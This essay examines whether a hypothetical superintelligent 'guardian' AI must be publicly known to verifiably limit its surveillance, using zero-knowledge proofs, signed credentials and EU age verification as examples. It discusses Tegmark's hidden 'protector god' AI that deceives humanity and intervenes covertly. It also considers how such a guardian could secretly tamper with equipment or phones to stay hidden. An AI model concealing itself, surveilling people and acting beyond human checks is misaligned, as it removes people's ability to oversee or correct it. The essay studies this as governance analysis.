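# Structured transparency and cryptographic verification: whether a guardian must be open to limit what it sees

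## Hidden and open guardians, and the idea of structured transparency

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that certain people learn certain facts for certain uses, and nothing more. The secret ballot is an old example, since it lets the public learn how many votes each candidate received without revealing how any individual voted. Over the past half-century, cryptographers have devised tools that do something similar for digital records. Some let a person prove a claim without handing over the documents behind it, and others let several organisations work out a joint answer while keeping their own files private.

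The tools of structured transparency are usually proposed for hospitals, banks and arms inspectors, but they also bear on a more speculative question about AI guardians. A guardian here is a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than people at practically every mental task, that has taken on the job of protecting humanity from catastrophe and must gather information about people to do it. An open guardian lets the public know that it exists and what its role is, while a hidden guardian conceals its existence. One argument for preferring an open guardian is that only an open one could use these tools to limit what it sees, because the tools depend on other people's participation and people can't take part in something they don't know exists.

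### Tegmark's two guardians

The physicist Max Tegmark describes both kinds of guardian in *Life 3.0* (2017), among a dozen futures that might follow the arrival of superintelligence. In the "protector god" scenario, an essentially omniscient AI looks after humanity while hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. It closely monitors all human activity and makes small interventions that people put down to luck. In Tegmark's example, a protector god in the 1930s could have seen what Hitler was planning and given him a fatal stroke. The AI hides from people for their benefit, so that they still feel in charge of their own lives.

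Tegmark describes the costs of hiding. The AI must let some preventable suffering happen, because too many lucky escapes would reveal it. (British codebreakers in the Second World War faced the same problem and acted on only some of their warnings of submarine attacks.) The AI may also hold back human technology so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape notice.

The open counterpart is the "benevolent dictator". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short guide to the book, describes a society in which everybody knows that the AI is in charge and enforces strict rules, and most people view this as a good thing. Tegmark adds that everyone wears a bracelet that lets the AI watch them in real time and punish, sedate or execute them.

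So openness alone does not protect privacy. The dictator is about as open as a guardian could be, and it watches everyone all the time. Anyone who favours an open guardian on privacy grounds can claim only that openness makes a certain kind of limit on surveillance possible, whether or not the guardian adopts one.

The two scenarios also differ in how much the AI rules. The dictator governs, while the protector god mostly leaves people to make their own decisions, so a reader who prefers one to the other may be reacting to that difference and hardly at all to whether the AI hides. Tegmark notes that, apart from the hiding, the protector god resembles the "Nanny AI" proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Comparing those two is probably fairer, because both interfere little and only the protector god hides.

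A third scenario, Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", shows what restraint without openness could look like. The Gatekeeper is an AI whose single goal is to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence while interfering as little as it can. It therefore uses the least intrusive surveillance technology possible, and its sabotage of offending researchers may go virtually unnoticed. It limits its own watching, perhaps severely, but only because its designers gave it that goal, and nobody outside would find out if it began to look further. Such a limit is self-imposed, meaning that the watcher keeps it and nobody else can check it. The argument about openness concerns verifiable limits, which somebody other than the watcher can check or enforce.

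### Why a guardian would need information about people

An AI could track asteroids without knowing anything about anyone, but it would probably have to watch people to guard against the dangers they create. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued the second point in a talk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global conference in San Francisco. Garfinkel observed that it was difficult at the time to hurt more than a few hundred people. Synthetic biology, cheap drone swarms or especially disruptive cyberweapons might change that within a few decades, though Garfinkel claimed no confidence about any one of them. As a thought experiment, Garfinkel imagined a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials. Someone would almost certainly use one, and catching the people who planned to would likely take very pervasive surveillance.

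By 2026 the biological version of this worry was common among people who work on AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked leading figures in the field for their biggest private fear, and almost all named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly to stop. The article calls this plausible but not likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of AI's dangerous capabilities producing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12%. This matters for privacy because, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, overseeing AI systems and their developers will not stop deliberate misuse, and somebody has to monitor what individual users do.

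None of this shows that a guardian would have to watch everyone. How much it needs to see depends on how many people could do great harm and how early their preparations become visible. But it would see far more than it needs to know. To find out whether anyone is assembling a pathogen, for example, it might see many people's purchases, messages and illnesses. A hidden guardian must also notice when somebody is close to discovering it.

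Arrangements of this kind involve a watcher, a watched party and often a data holder. The watcher is whoever wants to learn something, which may be a state, an inspector, a company or a guardian. The watched party is the person, firm or state that the information is about. The data holder is a third party, such as a phone company, that keeps records about the watched party. A guardian could get its information directly from the watched party or from the data holder, and in either case it could ask for the information or take it.

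### What structured transparency requires

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its general form. The paper credits the name to Eric Drexler, who later sketched a threat-monitoring system along these lines in *Security without Dystopia*. It defines structured transparency as the extent to which a system meets standards set in advance about who should be able to know what, when they should know it, and what they should be able to do with the knowledge.

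The definition leaves open what the standards should be. Trask and colleagues point to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that people care less about restricting information than about whether it flows in ways that suit the setting. Patients expect their doctor, but not their employer, to know about an illness. The tools enforce whatever standards their designers choose, so a guardian with excellent privacy engineering could still be a bad one. Trask and colleagues give the case of a malevolent actor who trains an algorithm on people's perfectly encrypted online activity and then uses the results to manipulate them.

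They also sort information flows by difficulty. Carrying a sealed message is the simplest. A harder case is a service provider that computes something from a person's data and returns the result without seeing the data. Aggregation, where the party at the centre wants to learn something for itself, is the hardest. That party may want one fact about one person in a very large dataset. A guardian searching for one would-be bioterrorist among billions of people has an aggregation problem.

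Showing a driver's licence to prove age illustrates most of the difficulties. When a customer orders a beer, the barman only needs to know whether the customer is old enough. The barman is the watcher, the customer is the watched party, and the licensing authority is the data holder. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, explain why the barman ends up seeing the whole card, including height and eye colour. A date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing, because the barman has to compare the rest of the card with the person holding it.

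Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem: people often have to share extra information to make one piece believable. Bundling matters largely because of the copy problem. Once the barman has read the customer's address, he can remember it, write it down or sell it, and the customer has no technical means of stopping him.

The traditional remedy is a trusted intermediary. The bar could post a doorman who inspects the card and tells the barman only "yes" or "no". But the doorman then knows everything on every card, so somebody has to oversee the doorman. This is the recursive oversight problem, in which each overseer is one more well-informed party who could misuse the information. It is acute for a guardian, which would know more than any doorman and which no human overseer could match. Bluemke and colleagues add an edit problem, in which a recipient cannot tell whether the sender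 altered a record before passing it on, as with a fake licence.

To deal with such problems, Trask and colleagues break structured transparency into five components. Not every case needs all five, but the licence can illustrate each of them:

- Input privacy is the ability to process information without seeing it. The check would run on the customer's date of birth, and the barman would never read the date. Tools for this include secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor.
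- Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the answer to the information behind it. This is subtler than it looks. If a regular asks for a beer every evening, and the check fails on Tuesday and passes on Wednesday, the barman has learned an exact date of birth from nothing but yes-or-no answers.
- Input verification lets the recipient confirm where the information came from. The barman needs to know that the licensing authority vouches for the date, and that it belongs to the person at the bar.
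- Output verification lets someone confirm that the processing was correct, for instance that the program compared the date of birth with today's date and the legal age, and did not simply print "yes".
- Flow governance concerns who can change the arrangement. If the bar's owner decides next month that the system should also report home addresses, some other party should be able to refuse.

In theory these aims conflict, because the more the barman can verify, the more he usually has to see. Trask and colleagues argue that digital tools greatly reduce this conflict, since a person can now prove one attribute without showing the rest, and an auditor can test records without reading them. They do not think any tool can solve the copy problem, but the tools mitigate it by reducing what there is to copy.

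The digital version of the licence is already arriving. Google tells developers that its phone wallet can use age attributes signed by a government or another trusted issuer to show that the owner is over 18 without revealing the date of birth. The wallet does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, announced that Google was releasing the underlying code for others to build on. According to the European Commission's *European age verification app to keep children safe online* (2026), an app for the same purpose was ready for deployment that April.

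Whalen (2026), in *Identity and Age Verification*, a talk to members of the web standards body W3C, was more cautious about the technology's readiness. Whalen said that formal security analysis is lacking, that researchers have demonstrated systemic weaknesses, and that some designs remain vulnerable to collusion between the parties. Whalen added that the Commission had published the app's code, and that feedback on it came within a day of the announcement. Outsiders could examine the app because they knew it existed and had access to its code.

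### The argument in steps

With these parts in place, the argument for an open guardian is short:

1. The tools of structured transparency limit a watcher only if someone other than the watcher does something, such as holding a secret, running a protocol or checking a result.
2. Nobody can do this for a watcher they do not know exists.
3. So a hidden guardian cannot use the tools to limit itself.

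The argument combines two largely separate literatures. Trask and colleagues do not discuss hidden watchers, and Tegmark's scenarios do not involve cryptography.

The digital licence makes step 1 look plausible. The licensing authority signs the date of birth, the customer's phone stores the signed record and produces the proof, and the bar's equipment checks it. Suppose the barman has secretly obtained a copy of the authority's database and looks customers up as they come in. He may be scrupulous and read only the year of birth, but nothing prevents him from reading the address as well, and neither the customer nor the authority would know if he did. Because his lookups bypass the cryptography, only his self-restraint limits what he sees. On this argument, a hidden guardian is in the same position, however good its character.

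The framework gives step 1 some support. Trask and colleagues describe the five components from the standpoint of a participant in the flow, and they consider flow governance satisfied only if everyone with a stake in the information has guarantees about how it is used. It is hard to see how people could rely on a guarantee about a flow they don't know exists.

Step 2 is weaker than it sounds, because people often take precautions against watchers they can't identify. Someone who encrypts a diary limits every possible reader, including those they don't suspect exist. An obvious reply is that this encryption only shuts readers out, whereas structured transparency must reveal one fact and withhold the rest. It is harder to say whether people can do that for a watcher they don't know about, and the answer may differ from tool to tool.

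The conclusion also does not settle whether a hidden guardian would see more than an open one. An open guardian could decline to use the tools, as Tegmark's dictator does, and a hidden one could be as sparing as the Gatekeeper. An open guardian need not publish its methods either. Garfinkel notes that governments often keep the details of their screening protocols secret to stop people from getting around them. An open guardian could do the same while acknowledging its existence and purpose.

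### Four things that "cooperation" may mean

Put briefly, the argument is usually that the tools "need cooperation" and a hidden guardian cannot get any. "Cooperation" here covers at least four different things, and the licence can be used to separate them.

Cooperation may mean taking an action, as the customer does by running the app on a phone and the licensing authority did by signing the record some years earlier. The authority did not know which bars the customer would visit, so a party can cooperate without having a particular watcher in mind.

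Openness may mean knowing who is watching. Suppose the person behind the bar is an undercover inspector. The customer does the same things and the proof works as before, but the customer is wrong about who has received it.

It may mean consenting. A customer can know who is asking, produce the proof, and still resent having to. Tegmark's dictator is an extreme case. Everybody wears the bracelet and knows what it does, and those who want more freedom keep quiet because a challenge would be suicidal. Everyone there acts knowingly, but it would be odd to say that those who want more freedom consent.

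Finally, it may mean being able to check. Garfinkel's example is a police dog trained to smell explosives. The officer learns whether the bag contains a bomb and, if the dog is accurate, nothing else about its contents. The bag's owner does nothing and may not have agreed to the search, but can see that the officer used a dog instead of rummaging by hand, and can hear whether it barked.

The argument holds only if the kind of cooperation the tools require is also the kind people cannot give to a watcher they have never heard of.

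| Sense of cooperation | Do the tools require it? | Can people give it to an unknown watcher? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Yes, according to step 1 | Perhaps: people sign and encrypt things without knowing who will read them |
| Knowing who is watching | It may depend on the tool | No |
| Consenting | Not for the mathematics to work, though perhaps for the arrangement to be legitimate | No |
| Being able to check | Yes, if the limit is to be verifiable | Doubtful: people can test a lock, but not whether an unknown watcher has found another way in |

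A defender of the hidden guardian will want "cooperation" to mean acting, since people might then do their part without knowing it. If it means consenting, step 2 is almost trivially true, but the argument is then about legitimacy and has little to do with how the tools work. The other two readings depend on what each tool requires of the person on the other side, and on how much that person has to know about the watcher.

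## How a zero-knowledge proof works and what the prover must supply

The digital licence relies on a zero-knowledge proof, in which a prover shows that a claim is true and a verifier checks it. In the bar, the customer's phone is the prover and the bar's equipment is the verifier. The prover needs a witness, which is the secret information that makes the claim true. The customer's witness is the record of their date of birth that the licensing authority signed.

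### The definition

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined zero-knowledge proofs in 1985. The formal definition has three conditions, which Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, restates:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts, except with a probability small enough to ignore.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept, however it cheats, except with a probability small enough to ignore.
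- Zero knowledge: if the claim is true, a program without the witness can produce a transcript that looks just like a real conversation between prover and verifier. Cryptographers call this program a simulator.

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, working alone, could write a transcript that nobody could tell from a real one. Anything the verifier could work out from the real transcript, such as a hint about the date of birth, they could also have worked out from their own. The verifier therefore learns nothing from the conversation except that the claim is true.

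The digital-rights group EFF explains in a discussion of age checks that soundness protects the verifier, while zero knowledge protects the person with the secret. A proof can have both properties, although they seem to conflict. If anyone can write a convincing transcript, it is unclear why a real one should convince the verifier. An example with small numbers shows why it does.

### A proof worked by hand

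The example uses a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, which Gopalakrishna also illustrates with small numbers, and requires only an understanding of remainders. Dividing successive powers of 2 by 23 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which the list repeats. The seventh entry, for instance, is 13 because 2^7 = 13 (mod 23). Since the list repeats every 11 entries, exponents that differ by 11 give the same result, and the prover can do arithmetic on exponents modulo 11.

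The prover's secret is x = 7, and everyone knows the number y = 13. The prover claims to know the exponent x for which 2^x = y (mod 23). One round goes as follows:

1. The prover picks a random number r, here 5, and sends the commitment t = 2^5 = 32 = 9 (mod 23).
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c between 0 and 10, here 3.
3. The prover sends the response s = r + cx = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26 = 4 (mod 11).
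4. The verifier checks that 2^s = t × y^c (mod 23). The left side is 2^4 = 16. On the right, 13^3 = 12 (mod 23), and 9 × 12 = 108 = 16 (mod 23). The sides agree, so the verifier accepts.

An honest prover always passes, because 2^(r + cx) equals 2^r × (2^x)^c. The verifier sees the response but not r, and r masks the secret.

Someone who doesn't know x can still pass by guessing the challenge correctly. They guess 3, for example, pick a response, and work out a commitment to match. If the verifier picks any other challenge, they can't answer it. Suppose they could answer both 3 and 5 for the commitment 9. The correct responses are 4 and 7, and subtracting one equation from the other gives 3 = 2x (mod 11), so x = 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges for the same commitment can therefore calculate the secret, and a cheat who can't calculate it has at most a 1 in 11 chance of passing. The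 chance of passing k rounds in a row is at most 11^-k, or about one in 26 billion for ten rounds.

The cheat's trick also makes the proof zero-knowledge. The simulator chooses the challenge 3 and the response 4 first, then computes the commitment t = 2^4 ÷ 13^3 = 16 ÷ 12 (mod 23). Dividing by 12 is the same as multiplying by 2, because 12 × 2 = 24 = 1 (mod 23), so t = 32 = 9. This gives the same transcript as before, 9, 3, 4, without using x = 7. If the verifier picked challenges by some rule instead of at random, the simulator would guess the challenge and start again whenever it guessed wrong, which takes about 11 attempts on average.

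What convinces the verifier, then, is the order of events: the prover had to send 9 before hearing 3. (In many practical systems a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint of the messages so far, supplies the challenge, so the verifier need not be present.)

Numbers this small give no security, because anyone can read down the list of powers, find 13 in seventh place and learn the secret. Extra rounds don't prevent this. Real systems use groups whose size is a number more than 70 digits long, where no known method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a reasonable time. One round is then enough, because a cheating prover has practically no chance of guessing the challenge.

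### Only a holder of the witness can make the proof

Some power of 2 must leave a remainder of 13, since 13 is on the list, and the prover demonstrates that they know the exponent. Cryptographers call this a proof of knowledge. It works because, as the calculation with two challenges showed, a prover who could answer reliably would have enough information to work out the witness. Even a highly intelligent prover needs the witness, and an AI that could break the cryptography would have found another way to get it.

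A watcher that lacks the witness therefore needs someone who has it to make the proof. If the watcher has taken the witness, it can look up the fact itself and doesn't need a proof. For example, a hidden guardian with a copy of the licensing authority's database could generate a valid proof that any adult customer is over 18, but it would already have read that fact in the database.

Step 1 of the argument for an open guardian looks right for zero-knowledge proofs. The watcher's view is limited because the witness stays with the prover, who must act before the watcher learns anything. But the mathematics requires only that the prover act. A prover under threat computes the same response as a willing one, and the calculation doesn't use the verifier's identity, so the definition alone gives no reason why the prover must know who is asking. Practical systems may add other requirements.

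The prover need not be the person being watched. A data holder such as a phone company could prove a fact about a customer without the customer's involvement or knowledge. For the customer, this would be much like secret surveillance, though the company would still control which fact it proved.

A hidden guardian could plant software on people's phones that makes the proofs without the owners doing or noticing anything, but the limit on what the guardian sees would still be self-imposed. Software that can read the signed record to make a proof can also send the record itself. The guardian wrote the software, and the owner, who doesn't know it is there, can't check which it does.

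### Proving that a number is under a limit

The method works for much more than secret exponents. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed, under standard assumptions, that any claim a computer could check quickly if it had the witness also has a zero-knowledge proof. Gopalakrishna applies this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people and pass work to one another. For example, an agent preparing a client's trade has to satisfy a second agent, responsible for risk, that the order is no larger than $10 million. Today the first agent would usually send the amount or simply assert that it had checked. In Gopalakrishna's system, it proves that the order is within the limit without revealing the amount.

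The agent first commits to the amount by computing C = vG + rH, where v is the amount, r is a random number, and G and H are fixed public elements of a group. Other parties can't read v from C, and the agent can't change v afterwards. Anyone can still do arithmetic on C without learning v, so the verifier computes cap × G − C, which is a commitment to the difference between the cap and the amount.

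The prover then shows that the amount and the difference both lie between zero and about 4.3 billion cents, the range that 32 binary digits can express. If the order is $7.35 million, the difference is $2.65 million and the proof succeeds. An order of $12.5 million would make the difference negative, which this arithmetic turns into a very large positive number far outside the range, so the proof would fail.

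One way to prove that a number fits in 32 binary digits is to prove that each digit is 0 or 1, using a pair of Schnorr proofs per digit. The prover does the true proof honestly and builds the false one backwards, as the simulator did. The verifier's challenge fixes the sum of the two proofs' challenges, so the prover can fake only one of them. Gopalakrishna built a version along these lines that took 749 milliseconds to make a 28.3-kilobyte proof. A more compact technique called Bulletproofs cut this to 6.2 milliseconds and 608 bytes, with 1.0 millisecond to check, on a single virtual processor core. The cap needs two such range proofs, which would still take only milliseconds. Gopalakrishna also made 2,000 random attempts to forge a proof for a digit that was neither 0 nor 1, all of which failed. Gopalakrishna rightly treats this as a check on the code, since the security rests on the mathematics.

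When proofs take little compute, a verifier can easily ask many questions, and the answers together can reveal more than each one alone, as they did when the barman learned a regular's date of birth. A verifier that can choose the limits could find the amount to the cent with about 30 questions. Gopalakrishna's system accepts only questions that a governance team has signed. This is chiefly to stop a compromised agent from swapping in a looser cap, but a fixed list also restrains the verifier. If a guardian were the verifier, the people who hold the witnesses could enforce a similar list by refusing to answer any other questions.

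Zero-knowledge proofs cannot settle every useful question. Gopalakrishna notes that judgements such as whether a message is appropriate for a client do not reduce to arithmetic. Whether somebody intends to commit mass murder surely doesn't either. The proofs also reveal some information, because an observer can see who proved what kind of claim and when. A burst of order-limit checks, for example, suggests that someone is trading.

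### The source-integrity gap

A proof about a number in a sealed envelope doesn't show where the number came from. The agent with the $12.5 million order could seal $7.35 million instead and give a valid proof about that figure. The proof ties the claim to the committed value but doesn't tie that value to the firm's real records. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and regards it, more than the computation needed for proving, as the main limitation of such systems.

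The firm can narrow the gap by running the prover beside its order database, so that the agent never handles the amount, and by having the database sign the commitment. Alternatively, the database can sign the amount and give it to the agent, which is then the only agent that sees it.

Gopalakrishna also designed a stronger remedy that uses a secure enclave, whose hardware signs a statement identifying the program that made the commitment. The software ran from end to end, but only with a mock signing authority in place of real hardware, so the test showed that the parts work together but not whether they are secure. Even with real hardware, a genuine program could still receive false data, so the enclave would also need its own encrypted connection to the database.

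Gopalakrishna adds that the system protects the firm only if no agent can place an order without a proof. Likewise, a proof can't limit what a watcher sees if the watcher can get the information another way, as the barman can with his secret copy of the licensing database.

### Signed credentials and age checks in late 2026

For facts about people, authentic input usually comes from an issuer that checks the fact once and signs a record of it. The prover's claim is then something like "I have a record with a valid signature from this issuer, and it shows that I am 18 or over". The record and signature are the witness. The prover can't substitute a false date of birth, because only the issuer can produce a valid signature.

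The European Union's age-verification scheme starts from signed records of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Operational, Security, Product, and Architecture Specifications*, a user installs an app and asks an approved provider for a proof of age. The provider confirms the user's identity, perhaps from a passport or a bank's existing checks, and sends a signed attestation to the app. When a website asks for proof, the user reviews and confirms the request, and the website checks the provider's signature against a list of approved providers. Like the licensing authority, the provider does its part in advance, but the user has to act on each request.

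The European Commission's *How it works* describes two ways for the app to present the attestation. The app can send the signed attestation itself. To stop websites from recognising a returning visitor, the provider issues attestations in batches and the app uses each one only once. Or the app can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid attestation without sending it.

The difference matters if the provider and the website share their records. A provider can recognise an attestation that it signed, and could tell the website whose it was. The cryptographer Lehmann raises this problem in slides about the EU's broader digital identity wallet, which also relied on batches. Lehmann concludes that the design did not meet the legal requirement that nobody be able to link a person's uses of the wallet. A zero-knowledge proof gives the provider nothing to recognise. This protects the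 user from anyone who obtains both sets of records, including a watcher the user has no reason to suspect.

In August 2026 the European Commission made the zero-knowledge proof the mandatory method, with the plain attestation as a fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. When the Commission declared the app ready that spring, the zero-knowledge feature was ready to activate on Android but unfinished for iPhones, as Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* reported. Seven countries, including France, Italy and Spain, are running pilots during 2026. In November the Commission updated the *EU Age Verification Blueprint* with instructions for testing the Danish and French versions.

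The full wallets, which will also hold documents such as driving licences and education records, are running late. Member states must offer one by 24 December 2026. Gatis Ozols, a Latvian official, said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the launch was likely in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) had reported that 24 of the 27 members were likely to miss the deadline. By then, digital-rights groups were warning that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

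The technique is decades old, and its slow uptake has little to do with speed. The EU's data protection supervisor notes in *TechDispatch #3/2025* (EDPS, 2025) that credentials which authenticate people without identifying them are not new but are not yet widely used. The law may now increase their use. Under the regulation behind the wallets, member states should build in zero-knowledge proofs, and a proposed EU KIDS Act would extend age checks to social media, games and AI services, with the wallets as the long-term means of checking, according to Burt (2026), in *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*.

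Age is an easy case, though. States have registered births for generations, so an issuer already knows a person's date of birth and can sign it. Most of what a guardian would want to know has no such issuer. A laboratory supplier could sign a record of what it sold to a customer, and the customer could then prove that the order contained nothing on a list of dangerous materials. But nobody can sign a record of what the customer secretly obtained elsewhere. A signature also shows only that the issuer vouched for something, so the proof will be just as valid if the issuer made a mistake or took a bribe.

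### What proofs about large AI models cost

An AI developer might want to prove to a guardian that a certain model produced a certain answer, or that it trained a model in a stated way, without revealing the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training). The parameters are then part of the witness, and the proof has to cover every step of an enormous calculation.

That takes far longer than proving that an order is under a cap. zkLLM, a system that Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, is a common point of comparison. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. This is about 60,000 times as long as Gopalakrishna's range proof takes. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes, and excludes such proofs from the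 system for that reason. Both models are small by the standards of 2026. The prover does almost all the computation, since the verifier of the 7-billion-parameter proof receives 183 kilobytes and checks them in 2.36 seconds.

*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a much faster method that gives up some secrecy. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation with a tree of hashes, then reveals the values along a path through the network and the parameters that connect them. The verifier recomputes that part and checks it against the commitment. Committing takes milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. Each check also reveals a few more of the model's parameters, which a developer may not want to disclose if it regards them as its most valuable secret.

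| What the prover shows | Time to make the proof | Size | Time to check | Does the secret stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 32-bit number is in range (Gopalakrishna) | 6.2 milliseconds | 608 bytes | 1.0 millisecond | Yes |
| One run of Llama-2-7B, using zkLLM (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | 388.3 seconds | 183 kilobytes | 2.36 seconds | Yes |
| One run of a model, using the faster method (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus 0.007 for each value opened | About 3.4 megabytes | 12.44 milliseconds | Only in part |

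*NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can prove different layers at once and the total time depends on the slowest layer. Each proof takes up about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 values wide. Those measurements come from models much smaller than Llama-2-7B, whose layers are 4,096 values wide. Splitting the job shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing.

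Proving times for training are harder to establish. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are estimates. The researchers timed individual operations on an A100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, and added up the times according to how many operations each model would need. They used made-up data and one short sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users were active on the machine. A developer can commit to a released model's parameters once and reuse the commitment in later audits.

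Zero-knowledge proofs also have a form of the source-integrity gap. In *NanoZK*, the verifier compares the commitment to the parameters with the model identity that the developer announced. A developer that announces one model and serves its customers another can still give valid proofs about the announced model. Similarly, a proof that one training run followed the rules shows nothing about a second run that the developer never mentioned.

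## Whether the verifier must be known to the prover

A prover who knew the challenge in advance could cheat, so someone else has to pick it. A guardian that sends people challenges can hardly hide from them, which seems to support the argument for an open guardian. But a guardian might stay hidden by listening while others send the challenges, or by reading proofs not addressed to it in particular.

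### Listening in on a proof

Quisquater, Guillou and Berson's *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* tells a story about a cave whose entrance forks into two passages. A wall between the far ends opens only to magic words. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words without revealing them. He walks down one passage, out of sight. The reporter then comes to the fork, tosses a coin and calls out which passage Mick must return by. Without the words Mick would fail about half the time, but he succeeds forty times in a row, which convinces the reporter.

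A jealous rival films the same scene with a lookalike who doesn't know the words. Half the takes fail, and the rival cuts them. The rival could have avoided the failed takes by agreeing on a list of "random" calls with the lookalike beforehand. The two tapes end up in court, where nobody can tell which is genuine. The first reporter has good reason to believe Mick but can't pass that reason on to anyone who only sees the tape.

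Like the court, an eavesdropper on a digital proof can't tell whether it is genuine, because the two parties could have staged the exchange. Pass's *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model* calls a protocol deniable if the verifier could have produced the transcript alone, as with ordinary zero-knowledge proofs.

The eavesdropper's doubt is about the challenge, so it goes away if they know the challenge was random. Someone who watched the reporter toss the coin would have as much reason to believe Mick as the reporter does. A hidden guardian could go further and tamper with the bar's equipment so that the guardian supplies the challenge after the customer's phone has sent its commitment. The guardian would then be the real verifier without the customer or the barman knowing, and the proof would still hide the customer's date of birth from it.

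So even an interactive proof doesn't require the prover to know who the verifier is. But a guardian able to break into the bar's equipment could probably break into the phone as well, so any limit on what it sees would be self-imposed.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Fiat and Shamir, in *How To Prove Yourself* (1986), described the verifier's role as "passive but crucial". The challenge contains no information and only has to be unpredictable to the prover. They therefore replaced the verifier with a hash function. The prover picks a commitment, hashes it together with the claim, and uses the result as the challenge. Anyone who reads the proof can recompute the hash and check the prover's response. A cheat can't choose the challenge first and work out a commitment to match, because each new commitment produces a new, unpredictable challenge.

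A cheat can still try many commitments in private and publish only one that works. Fiat and Shamir considered a one-in-a-million chance of success low enough for live checks, since nobody would present a forged passport at an airport on those odds. For the hashed version, they cut the chance per attempt to one in 2^72, or about one in 5 × 10^21.

The resulting proof still hides the witness, but it is no longer deniable. Pass points out that a recipient can forward it to others, and it will convince them too. Fiat and Shamir used this property to turn an identification method into a digital signature, which has to convince people who weren't there when the signer made it.

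The hash must cover everything the prover might want to change later. *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for proving which model a service used to score an AI's answers, hashes the whole public statement along with the prover's earlier messages. If it left something out, a dishonest prover could look at the challenge and then adjust that part to fit.

A family of proofs known as GKR has a more serious problem. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites a result by Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov that, for any hash function, they can construct a computation about which the proof system using that hash accepts a false statement. A live verifier who picks random challenges avoids this attack. Someone who only reads published proofs has to trust that the designers chose the hash well and that nobody rigged the computation.

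### Reading an exchange's proof of reserves

Cryptocurrency exchanges use public proofs to reassure their customers. An exchange holds coins for its customers, and the failures of Mt. Gox and FTX showed that some of those coins may be missing. According to *LPOR* (2026), a proof of reserves is meant to show that an exchange's holdings cover what it owes. In a common design, the exchange puts every customer's balance into a tree of hashes and publishes the top hash and the total. Each customer can check that the tree includes their balance, and the exchange separately shows that it controls enough coins to cover the total.

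*Applications Of Zero-Knowledge Proofs On Bitcoin* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof in which the prover shows that it controls more than a stated amount of bitcoin and did not spend it within certain blocks, the batches in which the Bitcoin network records transactions. The proof doesn't reveal the exact amount or which coins the prover controls.

A hidden guardian can download such a proof and check it, but learns no more from it than any other reader. The exchange limits what the guardian learns without suspecting that the guardian exists. So step 2 of the argument, that nobody can limit what a watcher learns without knowing the watcher exists, is false for publicly checkable proofs.

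But the guardian can use only what the exchange publishes. It can't choose which amount the exchange proves or ask for a new proof, even though the exchange may spend the coins in the next block. As *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (2026) explains, an insolvent exchange can make its debts look smaller by recording a customer's balance as zero. That customer can discover the fraud by checking how their balance was recorded, but a guardian without an account can't make this check.

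A bigger problem for the guardian is that people publish proofs mostly when somebody wants them. Exchanges have a reason to publish them because depositors want to know that their money is safe. Hardly anyone asks a hobbyist with a home laboratory to prove that they aren't assembling a pathogen, though a guardian would care much more about the laboratory than the exchange.

A guardian could try asking for proofs anonymously. In *Zaps and Their Applications*, Dwork and Naor describe proofs in which the verifier sends a single message that provers can reuse for any number of later claims. (The guarantee is weaker than zero knowledge. If a claim has two possible witnesses, the verifier can't tell which one the prover used.) The guardian could post such a message and wait for replies, but most people would have no reason to answer an anonymous request. It could conclude little from their silence,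 because they wouldn't know that anyone important was waiting.

### Signatures that need the signer's help

In the 1980s, cryptographers began to worry about unwanted verifiers, such as spies and blackmailers. An ordinary digital signature convinces everyone who sees it. In *Zero-Knowledge Undeniable Signatures*, Chaum considers this too much authentication for many purposes. For example, a sensitive business message is worth more to an industrial spy if anyone can check its signature.

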